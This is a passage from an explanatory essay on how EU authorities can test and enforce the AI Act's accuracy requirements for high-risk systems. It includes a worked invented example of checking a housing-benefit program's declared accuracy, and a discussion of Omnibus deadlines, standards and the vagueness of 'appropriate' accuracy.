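The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. This restriction matters less for questions about accuracy, because running a neural network on new cases reveals much more about how often it makes mistakes than reading its code does.

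The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. An authority could therefore sign up as an ordinary customer, which would prevent the provider from preparing a special version for the test. A body that enforces equality law can also ask the authority to organise a test if the system's documentation isn't enough to determine whether it discriminates.

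Not every country has a laboratory that can test high-risk AI systems, so *Article 84*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". Authorities can ask them for independent advice. Under the general regulation, such facilities also test products and develop new methods. Article 84 does not name a laboratory or set a deadline.

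Article 79 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, requires an authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users. The company gets at most 15 working days, which is enough to rewrite the instructions but may be too short to retrain and retest a model.

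If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from the national market or withdraw it. It then informs the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the measure stands and the other countries have to take similar steps. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure stands.

Breaches of the high-risk requirements can also lead to fines, up to the same maximum as for general-purpose models. But for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €120,000.

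For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter business premises in the EU and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company. No similar rule covers evaluations of general-purpose models, so the public is more likely to learn about a faulty hiring program than about a bad evaluation of the model inside it.

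### An invented case: a declared accuracy of 95%

A company sells a program that decides whether people qualify for housing benefit, one of the uses listed in Annex III. Its instructions declare an accuracy of 95%. An authority runs the program on 400 past applications for which experienced caseworkers have already determined the right answer. The program gets 368 right, or 92%.

The 95% Wilson interval for this result is 88.9% to 94.3%, so the declared figure lies just outside it. If the program's true accuracy on such cases were 95%, it would make 32 or more mistakes in 400 less than 1% of the time. With a smaller sample of 100 cases and 92 correct answers, the interval would be 85% to 96%, and the authority could not rule out the company's claim.

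The company's figure is uncertain too. If it comes from 950 correct answers out of 1,000, its interval is 93.5% to 96.2%, which overlaps with the authority's. If the two tests used equally difficult cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between their results about 4% of the time. The gap is still suspicious, but the company can argue that it reported its result honestly. Its defence would be stronger if it had also declared the interval, which Article 15 does not explicitly require.

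The authority must then look more closely at its own sample. Suppose the 400 cases divide up as follows:

| Part of the sample | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed forms | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Handwritten forms | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| Applicants born in the country | 320 | 304 | 95% |
| Applicants born abroad | 80 | 64 | 80% |

If the instructions say that the program is only for typed forms, a quarter of the test cases were outside its intended use. The program performs exactly as declared on the rest, so the authority has no grounds to challenge its overall accuracy. If the instructions do not mention handwriting and benefits offices receive it every day, the 95% figure is misleading. *Recital 74* of the AI Act urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements.

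The mix of test cases also has to match real use. If only 5% of real applications are handwritten, the expected accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 83%, or 94.4%. The authority's 92% would then be mostly a result of which forms it chose to test.

The program is close to its declared accuracy on average, but it is wrong for 20% of applicants born abroad and 5% of the others. With only 80 cases, the interval for its accuracy on applicants born abroad is wide, about 70% to 87%, but still far below 95%. The authority should test more of these applications and check whether handwriting explains the difference. Even if it does, applicants born abroad still receive more wrong decisions. Article 13 requires providers to include performance for particular groups in the instructions where appropriate.

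Testers need to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system makes more errors for some ethnic groups, but EU law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data. The Omnibus lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not work, but they must delete it once the bias is corrected. An authority that investigates a year later may find only the provider's summary and would then need to collect its own sample.

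Accuracy may also be the wrong metric. If 368 of the 400 applicants qualify for the benefit, a program that approves everybody would also be 92% accurate. The authority should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, as NIST does with false non-matches and false matches. A wrongful refusal that causes a family to lose its home does more harm than a wrongful approval that causes the office to overpay by a month's rent.

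A single run of 400 cases does not measure reliability. If the program uses a language model, the authority should submit the same applications several times and report how many applicants get different decisions.

### Application dates, standards and authorities

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk requirements were due to apply:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
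| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems that are already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so a company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could sell it unchanged for years. This rewards companies for launching early and leaving old systems unchanged, although software that needs regular updates may soon lose the exemption. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, such as the housing benefit program, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

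The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

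On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers quality management (how a company organises its work), which is the subject of Article 17, so no harmonised standard yet covers any of Articles 8 to 15.

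The delay increases outside testing, at least on paper. Until the standards or common specifications are available, neither providers of high-risk biometric systems nor product manufacturers can choose to assess themselves. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws also assess AI, if they meet certain conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

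The European Commission's request includes separate specifications for accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's July list of European drafts, included standards on risk management, bias, data quality and the accuracy of computer vision. An international committee was drafting one on the accuracy of language systems. CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication was planned for January 2027.

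To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft goes well. They will address any comments in the next version, so companies may have to follow a standard with known faults for a while. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

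The Commission's register listed single points of contact in only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). More states may have registered one since, and a country can have a working authority before it registers a contact. Hiring people who can assemble 400 representative benefit applications and establish the right answers will take longer than registering a contact, which requires little more than a name and an address.

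### Whether "appropriate" accuracy is enforceable

Article 15 does not set a minimum accuracy for any system. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act does not clearly define the article's main terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these two subjects.

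The vagueness is a problem for both companies and authorities. The maker of the housing benefit program cannot look up whether 92% is enough, and a court may hesitate to uphold a fine for missing a target that nobody had stated. National authorities could also disagree, so the same program might pass in Portugal and fail in Denmark.

Defenders of the wording can reply that no single accuracy threshold would suit every system. Recital 74 ties the required level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An accuracy of 92% might be excellent for a program that suggests which applications a caseworker should read first, but it would be terrible for one that decides alone whether an emergency caller needs an ambulance, because 80,000 of every million decisions would be wrong. A threshold fixed by law in 2024 might also be far too low for the systems of 2028.

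This is a good argument against a single threshold for all uses, but not against thresholds for particular uses. A standard could set one limit for wrongful refusals of benefits and another for missed emergencies. The drafts on computer vision and language may not set such limits, because their titles refer to "evaluation methods", which suggests rules for measuring accuracy rather than for how much accuracy is enough. Common methods would still be useful, because they would at least stop a company and an authority from arguing about handwriting after the test.

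Until there are agreed thresholds, an authority can compare the program's 92% with the company's declaration, with the threshold the company set under Article 9, and with the scores of rival products and the caseworkers who did the job before. If two rivals score 97% on the same applications and caseworkers score 96%, the company will struggle to argue that its program is state of the art. If the rivals score 90%, the authority will struggle to argue that 92% is inappropriate, even if it considers all the products too inaccurate for such decisions.

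The first cases will therefore probably concern missing test reports and false declarations, which are easier to prove. A company could settle a case about a false declaration by lowering the accuracy stated in its instructions from 95% to 90%, without improving the program. Benefits offices would then have the correct figure and could choose another supplier. People applying for benefits have no say in which program is used, so they depend on authorities being willing to enforce the vaguer requirement.
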